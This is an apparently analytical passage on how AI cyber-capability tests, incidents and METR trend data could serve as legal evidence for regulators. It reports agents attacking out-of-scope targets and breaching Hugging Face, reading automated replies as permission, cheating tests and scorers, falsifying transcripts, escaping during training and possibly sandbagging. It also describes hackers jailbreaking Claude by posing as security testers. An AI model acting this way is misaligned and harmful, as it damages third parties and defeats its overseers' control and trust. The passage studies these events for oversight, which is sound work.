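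An official should therefore be careful about claiming that the newer version of Mythos Preview was twice as good because it succeeded six times instead of three. If the two versions were equally capable, a difference at least that large would appear about 37% of the time. Small counts also change easily. GPT-5.5 scored 3 of 10 in May, but 2 of 10 in AISI's earlier figure, reported in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

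This uncertainty doesn't matter if the question is whether the model can do the task at all, because one genuine success shows that it can. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such a result a lower bound, because the model can do at least this much and perhaps more.

The success has to be genuine, though. In July 2026 AISI said it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model reached the goal by exploiting a mistake in the test, it may not have the ability the test was meant to measure. A company challenging the evidence should ask for the records of the successful runs, and the regulator should already have read them.

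A success also proves the ability only under the conditions of the test. In Zero Energy, a configuration error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI had intended, although the models had no login credentials. The 23 successes therefore show that the Astra models can take over this network from a position partly inside it, but not that they could break in from outside, which AISI plans to test separately.

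### Proving that it can't

Suppose a company's model fails all ten attempts at a range and the company tells a judge that it can't carry out such attacks. If the model's true success rate were 26%, the chance of ten failures in a row would be

0.74^10 ≈ 0.05

Ten failures in ten attempts rule out success rates above about 26% at 95% confidence (a one-sided limit, because only the upper end is in dispute). A model that succeeds one time in ten would fail all ten attempts 35% of the time. But an attacker who tried it once on each of twenty similar networks would have an 88% chance of breaking into at least one.

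To show that the rate is below 1%, the company would need 299 failures without a single success:

0.99^299 ≈ 0.05

This isn't necessarily expensive. Doing 299 runs would cost about $50,000 at $168 each, the median for GPT-6.2 Astra's attempts at Zero Energy. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, describe a method that checks results as they come in and needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the ability is absent. They also found that several widely cited evaluations that reported no dangerous capability were too small to support the policy claims attached to them.

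Testers may also fail to get the best out of a model, and running more trials doesn't solve that. Barnett and Thiergart cite an older test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of one class of software flaw. Another team gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% when allowed several. The token budget matters too. AISI found that Mythos Preview kept improving up to the limit of 100 million tokens, and expected it to do better with more. A model might even recognise a test and deliberately do badly.

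This asymmetry hurts a company that argues the danger is imaginary. The government needs only one well-documented success, which no number of failures can refute. Even if no model has succeeded yet, the company can prove only that the success rate is low with the tools and budget tested.

But this doesn't let the government presume that every model is dangerous until somebody proves otherwise. Nobody can completely rule out a hidden ability in any model, even one that has been used harmlessly for years. If that possibility were enough, the regulator could justify any measure against any developer, and under *Pfizer*, EU institutions may not act on a purely hypothetical risk. Under *Brown* and *Benzene*, the government has to prove its case, so the company could win without proving that its model is safe.

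### OpenAI's "Critical" designation

On 1 September 2026, three months before the Zero Energy results, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to meet the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack against hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

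Astra scored 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in its training data, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, Astra compromised a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

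The designation is stronger evidence than the precautionary biology labels of 2025. OpenAI had earlier said only that Astra might reach the Critical level, but in September it said it believed Astra had reached it. The finding was also inconvenient for the company, which had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened its safeguards.

A sceptical lawyer could still object that the first condition requires exploits in *many* critical systems, while OpenAI's main published examples are one browser and one operating system. AI companies can also benefit from making their products sound formidable. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who accused Anthropic of exaggerating about Mythos. Some of them pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests.

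Outside tests of Astra help answer these doubts, although their results are mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed in real software, including widely deployed programs. But Astra failed most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges and all of those in the top category.

Zero Energy is closer to OpenAI's second condition. AISI gave the models only an objective, and they developed new methods when they met unfamiliar problems. According to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026), AISI's researchers said their findings supported the conclusion that both Astra models were at the Critical level. A regulator relying on the designation should also cite the AISI tests, so she isn't depending on a company's judgment about its own product.

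### Attacks that nobody requested

A cyber range measures what a model can do when someone tells it to attack. On 28 September, AISI published a test of what GPT-6 Astra would do without permission. In a simulation, the model was supposed to carry out a security test within a defined scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software other people rely on. That software was outside the permitted scope. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the classifiers OpenAI uses to block such activity.

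AISI then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, but Astra still occasionally completed an attack on an out-of-scope target. The model often sent a request for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

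OpenAI had reached a more favourable conclusion from its own tests. After its agents compromised Hugging Face's systems in July, it set up "honeypots", tempting targets that a model could attack instead of doing its assigned work. GPT-5.6 Sol went for the targets in 56% of those tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI also reported in Astra's system card that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

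Astra was therefore better behaved than its predecessor in OpenAI's tests and worse in AISI's. Both results can be right, because the tests offered different opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI had put particular effort into training Astra to stay within its authorised scope, which may have worked better in situations like the honeypots than in the one AISI created. A perfect score on one test doesn't prove that a model lacks a harmful tendency, just as ten failed attempts don't prove that it lacks an ability.

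The government could easily overstate AISI's percentages as well. They come from one simulated scenario, so 29.2% is not an estimate of how often Astra would attack outsiders in ordinary jobs. AISI said the test's main limitation was simulation awareness, since the model may have acted differently after noticing signs that its surroundings weren't real. It concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation. The uncertainty also depends on the number of runs. If 29.2% means 7 runs out of 24, the 95% confidence interval is about 13% to 51%, but if it means 292 out of 1,000, the interval is about 26% to 32%.

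### From the range to a real network

A company that can't deny the test results will argue that real targets are different. That argument is very strong for The Last Ones, because AISI itself said that the range had no active defenders or defensive tools and that the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access.

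Zero Energy weakens the argument but does not refute it. The network had automated protection on its machines, but Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several ways it was still easier to attack than a real target. No security team was watching, AISI had turned off one Windows protection for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest updates. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations use.

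Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK's cyber defence agency, said that the results didn't prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British corporate networks on their own. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. It may have been harder to attack than a neglected local business's network, though it was easier than a well-run bank's.

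AISI also disabled the models' safeguards. Ordinary customers get Astra with safeguards, and OpenAI says that when it tested the model with attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. As with the biology tests, results without safeguards are more relevant to models that anyone can download. Haigh expects downloadable models with abilities like Astra's during 2027, because downloadable models have recently been four to six months behind the leaders. But AISI has warned that its measurements of the gap don't predict whether downloadable models will match the more recent jumps in ability.

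Defenders can use the same models. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, based on work with the NCSC, describes how AI could help them strengthen systems, detect intrusions and respond automatically. OpenAI was reporting the two previously unknown flaws from its tests to the software's maintainers, who can fix them for all users. Tests on a range without defenders can't show whether attackers or defenders gain more from a model. If organisations repair flaws faster than attackers exploit them, a more capable model could make networks safer, but organisations that rarely install updates will benefit much less.

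Human hackers already break into corporate networks, so a model adds to the danger only if it makes attacks cheaper, more frequent or available to more people. The regulator's best argument is cost, because at $168 for a median run, a criminal group could afford to try hundreds of networks. But AISI didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, whereas the biology trial compared students with and without chatbots.

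### Fact and inference in court

If the regulator can produce the records, a court could treat it as proved that GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened simulated network 12 times out of 12 without human help. It could also accept that Astra attacked targets outside its permitted scope in AISI's simulation, and that OpenAI believes the model meets the company's Critical threshold. Nobody else was attacking the simulated network, so the test, unlike the studies in *Brown*, leaves no doubt about cause and effect.

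The company may object that AISI is part of the British government, so a British regulator who cites it is relying on her own government's evidence. Her best answer is a similar result from an independent source. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, introduces open ranges that a court's own expert could use. Leading AI systems completed a substantial share of its tasks, which included moving through networks like those of real companies.

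Any claim about what the models could do outside the range is an inference, but some inferences are much safer than others. It is a fairly safe inference that the Astra models could take over some poorly defended real networks, and the NCSC has given reasons for drawing it. Under *Turner* and *TikTok*, a court would probably call it a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. The evidence gives less support to the claim that the models could defeat an alert security team, which no AISI range has yet tested.

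The hardest claim to support is that such attacks would cause a catastrophe. A court applying *Benzene* would want to know how often people will try, how often they will succeed and how much damage they will do. The ranges help answer the second question, but only for undefended networks. Cooling Tower comes closest to answering the third because it involves industrial systems, but it is a simulation, and the model completed it in only 3 of 10 attempts. A regulator who needs to show more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage will need other evidence of harm on that scale.

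## Incidents: what documented events prove

AISI's ranges contained only fictional companies, but in July 2026 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into a real one. A company can criticise a simulation, but it will find it much harder to argue that the danger is imaginary when a victim has described the attack.

Judges care about this difference. The government won *Turner* with evidence of what was already happening to broadcasters, and an incident can support a forecast about AI in the same way. But under *Rehman* the government would also have to prove that the incident happened. If the regulator lists five incidents and two are discredited under cross-examination, the judge may doubt the other three.

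### Four questions about any incident

The regulator should ask whether anyone besides the developer has confirmed the event. Developers know the most about what their models did, but they may want to hide a failure or advertise a powerful product. Evidence from the victim or an outside investigator is therefore valuable even if it is less complete.

She also has to show that the model caused the event. In November 2026, technical failures disrupted Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines and JPMorgan Chase. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated an unnamed contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible, while saying he was 98% certain the failures weren't cyber attacks. Investigators traced the aviation failure to a router installation, JPMorgan blamed a software bug, and Microsoft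 blamed a lack of network capacity. The outages are therefore useless as evidence about AI, even though they did more visible damage than most real AI incidents.

The third question is how bad the event was. The answer should separate the damage that occurred from the damage an intruder could have done with the same access.

Finally, she needs to know whether the incident would happen again. A new rule only affects the future, so an incident is weak evidence for one if the developer has fixed its cause and no other developer has the same problem.

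What an incident proves also depends on who was in charge of the model. Misuse by outsiders shows that people with bad intentions want to use AI and can get something out of it. A developer can lose control of its own system without anyone having bad intentions, so the developer's good character is no defence. The two kinds of incident should be counted separately, because ten cases of misuse don't make it any more likely that a model will attack someone on its own.

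### Misuse: the GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against companies and government agencies. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. The group attacked about 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

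The hackers got Claude to cooperate by claiming that they worked for security firms and were testing their clients' defences. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that each looked legitimate. Claude then mapped the targets' networks, found flaws, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen credentials and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. The hackers chose the targets, and Claude needed their approval before it broke in, used the credentials on sensitive systems or took data.

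Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, but a lawyer would ask what this percentage measures. In one of the company's examples, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. The person accounted for at most 14% of the time (10 minutes out of 70) but a much larger share of the important decisions.

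Independent confirmation is the weakest part of the case. BleepingComputer, a security news site, noted that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other defenders can look for in their own systems. The company also didn't answer the site's requests for technical details. The Stack quoted a security consultant who complained that the report gave no hint of how Anthropic had attributed the attack. Ars Technica reported doubts about the attack's autonomy in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists the hackers as "reportedly" using Claude Code.

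When the report alarmed a US senator, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told him he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. Meta competes with Anthropic, so LeCun wasn't neutral either. The report was also awkward for Anthropic because it described hackers fooling the company's own model.

With Anthropic's account records and testimony from the victims it notified, a court could probably find that someone had used Claude in real intrusions. Attributing the intrusions to China would require separate proof, which the regulator may not need unless its rule is aimed at Chinese customers. A rule about dangerous capabilities depends mostly on what Claude did for the hackers.

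It is harder to say how much Claude added. A well-resourced state group like GTG-1002 could presumably have hacked some of these targets without Claude, and the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source tools. Claude also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting credentials that didn't work, so people had to check its results. The best evidence of uplift is that the system made several requests per second at its peak, which no human team could have matched. Anthropic inferred that less experienced groups could now potentially mount attacks on this scale, but GTG-1002 was not such a group.

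Misuse has continued, although it isn't clear how much of it is comparable. Malpedia, a catalogue of research on malicious software, attaches 37 activity codes to Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. Each code identifies a group or operation that Anthropic tracks, but doesn't show whether anyone was harmed.

### Loss of control: the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026, it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems and said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It did not yet know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Five days later, OpenAI admitted that its own agents had carried out the intrusion.

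The agents had been taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test in which a model has to exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden "flag". OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

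#### Who confirmed it

The Hugging Face breach is by far the best documented incident. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its own records. It had therefore established that an attack took place before OpenAI said anything. OpenAI then published an account, against its own interest, that attributed the breach to one of its models.

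Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and read messages and transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

A company's lawyer could still question the investigation by Wijk and colleagues on several grounds. OpenAI chose the dates they could investigate, could remove non-public information from their report, and agreed with them on seven questions to address. They couldn't run the main model involved. The transcripts were so long that they had to delegate much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, another model that took part in the attack, and they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in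 future influenced some judgment calls about drafting and redaction.

These weaknesses cast much more doubt on claims about why the agents acted as they did than on the fact that the intrusion happened, which doesn't depend on GPT-5.6 Sol's interpretation.

#### Whether the models caused it

Nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw in the test software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent that described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning and then continued with it. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

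The agents tried to pass the test by cheating. They had worked out how to produce the flag, but believed an automated scorer would check whether they had found it in the permitted way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check, so the agents gained nothing.

OpenAI contributed to the result by reducing the models' safeguards for the test and including 198 tasks, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI blamed a failure of alignment (getting a model to act as its developer intends) as much as a failure of security. The agents still picked the target and planned the attack themselves. A company could argue that the real cause was a badly run test, but a regulator worried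 about loss of control doesn't have to show that the developer was blameless.

#### How bad it was

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's internal messaging platform. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that appeared related to cybersecurity tests. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models or software packages.

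The agents could have done more damage than they did. According to OpenAI's timeline, they gained administrator-level access to several of Hugging Face's computing clusters and collected database and cloud credentials from four regions. Criminals with that access might have stolen customers' private work or tampered with files that other developers download. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

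After the attack on Hugging Face, agents also took over one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company quarantined the main model and delayed some of its most important training.

#### Whether it would happen again

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes earlier signs of similar behaviour that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and reports that the agents had also accessed other third parties' systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and expected many models from other developers, including downloadable ones, to have comparable abilities soon.

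OpenAI strengthened its security after the July incident, but on 20 September another agent allegedly escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to California's complaint against the company, OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, yet the training run continued for two hours. The harm was trivial compared with July's, but the episode is useful evidence on whether such incidents recur because it happened after the security improvements.

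In July, more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began joined in. But if the "tens of thousands" of agents OpenAI launched numbered at least 20,000, no more than 3.5% of them took part. An official who quoted only the first figure to show how easily such an attack spreads would mislead the court.

### Other cases since the summer of 2026

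Anthropic checked its own record after OpenAI's admission. At the end of July, it revealed that its models had breached three organisations (Mousicos, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Reveal Their Models Breached Organizations*). This disclosure makes it difficult to dismiss the Hugging Face incident as one company's mistake. But the breaches Anthropic disclosed lack the kind of public record that a victim and outside investigators produced in the OpenAI case, so the regulator should try to obtain statements from the three organisations.

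In August, CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) described unauthorised actions by agents based on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol during security evaluations. *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) reports AISI's finding that agents acted without authorisation on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, or 8% (95% confidence interval about 4% to 15%, if the runs were independent). AISI's account is fairly credible because AISI doesn't sell models and was admitting to a problem in its own tests. The figure counts test runs, so it doesn't measure how many victims there were or how serious each action was.

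The Australian case is more sensitive because it involves a government's data. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports an allegation that OpenAI models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. A claim in an American complaint doesn't establish what the models saw or whether they harmed anyone. The Australian agency's access logs, or its officials' testimony to a parliamentary committee, would be much better evidence.

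In October, the research company Trajectory Labs told AI agents to find the official answers to mathematics problems supposedly from a test belonging to the research group Epoch AI, and never to give up. The problems didn't exist, so the task was impossible. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian summary of reporting by BleepingComputer, describes about 40 agents probing Epoch AI's live website for administrators' credentials and private records. Epoch AI set up a decoy and a channel for agents to message its staff. In three hours, it recorded 36,411 requests to the decoy and 487 messages.

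Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI couldn't confirm this. The regulator could therefore use the probing to prove that such behaviour occurs, but it couldn't justify an order against Google because it couldn't prove which developer's model was responsible.

| Event | Source of confirmation | Role of the AI | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002, 2025 | Anthropic | Most of the tactical work, under human direction | A handful of intrusions |
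| Hugging Face, July 2026 | Victim, developer and outside investigators | Chose and attacked the target without instructions | Some private data and credentials taken |
| Anthropic's three breaches | Anthropic | Breached outside organisations | Three organisations affected |
| Australian websites, June 2026 | Allegation in California's complaint | Accessed non-public data | Not established |
| AISI's test runs | AISI | Unauthorised live-internet action in 10 of 122 runs | Not measured by the count |
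| Epoch AI's website, October 2026 | Target and experimenter, but not on which model | Probed a real site during an impossible task | Unwanted traffic and attempted access |

### The California lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He accuses the company of misleading the public about its safety practices and creating a public nuisance, which in California law means something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it operates and give up profits from the practices he calls risky.

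OpenAI answered that the lawsuit singled it out for a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified. This may help OpenAI rebut the accusation that its conduct was unusually bad, but it also helps a regulator who wants an industry-wide rule, because OpenAI is conceding that the problem is common.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", in a statement quoted by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These cases range from unauthorised internet access to the Hugging Face attack, so not all of them were successful cyber attacks. No court has ruled on the allegations, so for now the regulator can cite the complaint only as evidence of what California alleges. She would do better to obtain OpenAI's underlying list.

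### How far the incidents fall short

The complaint also shows the main problem with self-reporting. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents when California sued, about a third of the number it had given investigators. Other developers may have had fewer incidents, looked less carefully or kept quiet, and the public record doesn't show which. A regulator who treats the company that reports the most incidents as the most dangerous will give the others a reason to report less.

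Most of the loss-of-control cases happened in tests, where developers had often reduced the safeguards. Cyber tests also require models to hack something. A company can fairly object that this behaviour doesn't show what an ordinary customer's chatbot would do. The objection is weaker against a measure aimed at development, because developers run these tests routinely and the tests led to breaches of real organisations.

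The regulator also can't reliably estimate the rate of incidents without knowing how many agents ran, for how long, and with what access. AISI's tests comprised 122 runs, but nobody has published comparable figures for the industry. Without them, a rise in reported incidents could mean that models have become more dangerous, that companies run more of them, or that people have started looking for incidents.

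The incidents described here fall short most in severity. None came close to the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that several AI laws and proposals use as thresholds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A court might give his forecast some weight because he knows the technology well, but the events of July don't prove it.

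### Near misses in other fields

The regulator can answer that other safety authorities don't wait for deaths. In 1974, a United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States set up a confidential system for reporting such events in 1976.

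Nuclear regulators also learned to take near misses seriously. In 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators closed off the leak in about 20 minutes. At Three Mile Island in 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open for more than two hours, and part of the reactor core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now analyses near misses by calculating the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed.

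This precedent strongly supports collecting reports of near misses, but it is weaker support for the claim that a near miss in AI shows a high risk of catastrophe. The aircraft nearly hit the same mountain, and the reactors had the same kind of valve. By contrast, an AI disaster would require agents to have a more critical target than Hugging Face and a reason to do serious damage there, and defenders would have to fail to stop them. Nobody has measured how likely these conditions are.

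Suppose that three safeguards stand between an intrusion and a disaster, and that each fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 1,000

But if one stolen administrator's password defeats all three, the chance could be close to 1 in 10. The Hugging Face agents collected credentials that opened several systems, so assuming independence would be risky, but the regulator still can't tell from this which figure to use.

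The absence of disasters doesn't settle the matter either. Suppose the 80 or so incidents at OpenAI were independent and equally dangerous, and none caused a catastrophe. This would rule out, at 95% confidence, a catastrophe rate above about 3.7% per incident:

0.963^80 ≈ 0.05

Another 80 incidents at that rate would produce about three catastrophes on average. The record is also compatible with a rate of zero. But the incidents varied greatly and some were probably related, so the calculation is even less reassuring for the company than it appears.

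Courts would probably treat the near misses differently depending on the legal test. The Hugging Face incident helps establish the "real possibility" of harm that *Rehman* requires, and it makes it difficult to call a cyber attack by AI agents "purely hypothetical" under *Pfizer*. In a *Benzene* case, a near miss wouldn't be enough without a credible estimate of the remaining steps to harm.

### What reporting duties have produced

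Governments have started to require incident reports, but little information from them is public. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The EU's AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Neither office appears to have published a count of the reports it has received. California's office must publish anonymised summaries each year, starting in 2027.

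Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that risks once considered hypothetical had become "serious, documented concerns". But they say California still needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and to decide how to sort through it.

The definitions may be part of the problem. Under SB 53, loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the behaviour shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to elicit it.

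The Hugging Face attack is hard to classify under this wording. As far as is known, it injured nobody. Agents did falsify entries in about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, but these were small trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not the staff. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. California could argue that the attack was reportable, and OpenAI could dispute that.

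So far, the public has learned more from other sources. Hugging Face disclosed its own breach, and developers published accounts voluntarily. The figure of more than 80 incidents came from what OpenAI told Bonta's office, which had also served the company with a subpoena in October.

A regulator needs more than a count of incidents to establish what caused them. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search training data for similar behaviour. Wijk and colleagues investigated at OpenAI's invitation. They got most of the transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, but they had no access to the main model, and their scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training. A regulator who wanted the missing evidence would need a legal right to obtain it.

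## Trends, forecasts and expert panels

The regulator's order concerns a model that nobody has trained yet, so she cannot rely only on tests and incidents involving existing models. To estimate what the new model could do, she can extend a trend or ask experts what they expect. *Rehman* and *Turner* do not rule out either method, but a judge will want to know how she chose the trend and why the other side's experts disagree with hers.

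### How METR builds a time horizon

The best-known trend in AI comes from METR, which measures models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. If a model has a 50% time horizon of two hours, METR expects it to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

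METR starts with a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark automatically. It pays professionals to do as many of them as it can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. The model then tries each task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results. The formula, which METR (2026) sets out in full, amounts to

odds of success = (h / t)^β

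where h is the model's 50% horizon, t is the length of the task, and β measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is close to the curve for Claude Opus 4.6. On a one-hour task the odds are about 4.4 to 1, so the model succeeds 82% of the time. On a 48-hour task it succeeds 30% of the time. Its 80% horizon is only about 1.2 hours.

Officials can easily misdescribe these numbers. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works alone for 12 hours, since models usually finish much faster than people. Nor does it mean that the model has a 50% chance of success on every 12-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. It always succeeded at a third of the tasks of about that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results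 on the rest.

### Three growth rates

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates based on 228 tasks. The doubling time depends heavily on where the trend starts. The last column of the table shows how long a 12-hour horizon would become after one year at each rate.

| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | 12 hours becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6 times | about 43 hours |
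| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9 times | about 83 hours |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17 times | about 210 hours |

The 196-day doubling time gives a forecast of about one working week, while the 89-day doubling time gives about five. A regulator who presents only the 89-day figure will be open to challenge, because the other side's expert will cite the 196-day figure. METR also published no confidence interval for the fastest rate. For the trend since 2023, the interval was 107 to 161 days, which alone gives forecasts from about 58 to 128 hours.

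A newer measurement allows a rough check of the trend. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's evidence in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the doubling time is now roughly 3.6 months. Astra came out about seven months after Opus 4.6. In that time, the three rates in the table would have turned 12 hours into roughly 60, 37 or 25 hours, and the middle rate came closest to a work week of about 40 hours. This gives some support for using the trend, but METR had changed the tasks in the meantime, and the starting figure of 12 hours was very uncertain.

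### How large the errors are

Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so few tasks were left that could show the limit of its ability.

METR also had to correct its software, which until March 2026 included a penalty that made the fitted curves slightly too shallow and so exaggerated the 50% horizons of strong models. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, a smaller effect than several of the remaining uncertainties. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR doesn't think Anthropic trained on the public tasks, and suspects the gap comes from a handful of tasks the model happened to be good at.

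In one experiment, METR altered Opus 4.6's record so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the record but lowered the 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. The real model had failed a few very easy tasks, and the formula could fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which raised the estimated horizon. A lawyer challenging the estimate would certainly cite this result from METR's own publication.

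The times people need to complete the tasks are uncertain too. METR thinks 31 of the tasks take people eight hours or more, but it had measured times for only five of these and estimated the rest. METR calculates that 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length.

These errors distort the trend less than they distort any single figure. If every horizon were twice as long as it should be, the doubling time would be the same. METR (2026) therefore stands by the long-run rate but says it does not know whether Claude Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. But an error that affects long tasks more than short ones would change the doubling time, and the long tasks have few measured times. Changing the tasks also changed the estimated rate. When METR enlarged its suite in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

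By the summer of 2026 the old suite was nearly useless for measuring the best models. The Decoder reported that only five of its 228 tasks were meant to take people 16 hours or longer, and METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview had already scored "at least 16 hours".

Then GPT-5.6 Sol cheated. In some tasks it exploited bugs in the test to find out what the hidden checks were looking for, and METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same setup. It published three estimates:

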